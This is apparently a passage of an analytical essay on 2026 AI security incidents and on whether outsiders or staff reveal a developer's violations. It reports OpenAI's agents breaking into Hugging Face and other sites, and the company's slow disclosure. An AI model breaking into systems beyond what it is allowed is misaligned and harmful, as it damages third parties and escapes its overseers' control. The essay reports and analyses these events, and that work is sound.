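The AI security incidents of 2026 offer a small test of who reveals what happens inside a developer, although they did not breach an agreement between companies or states. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Koch and his co-authors write that OpenAI disclosed this only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. That does not prove that OpenAI was hiding the attack, since it may not yet have known that its agents were responsible.

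OpenAI kept quiet about at least one other incident for weeks until outside investigators found it, according to Koch and his co-authors. They appear to mean an attack on a German-language wiki, which Reuters reported. They also mention incidents involving an Australian Medicare site and US government websites, but do not say who discovered them. Altman responded to criticism of the delays by saying that OpenAI had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

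None of these accounts credits an employee with the first public disclosure. Some staff may have raised the matter inside the company or spoken to evaluators in confidence, and Hugging Face may have gone public before anyone at OpenAI had time to decide what to do. Koch and his co-authors support whistleblowers and want to show that companies cannot police themselves, so they had reason to choose cases where OpenAI was slow.

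Hugging Face could detect the attack because it happened on its own servers. If a company secretly trained a model above an agreed limit, outsiders would have no intrusion to detect. These incidents therefore probably overstate how often outsiders would discover violations of an AI agreement without help from staff.
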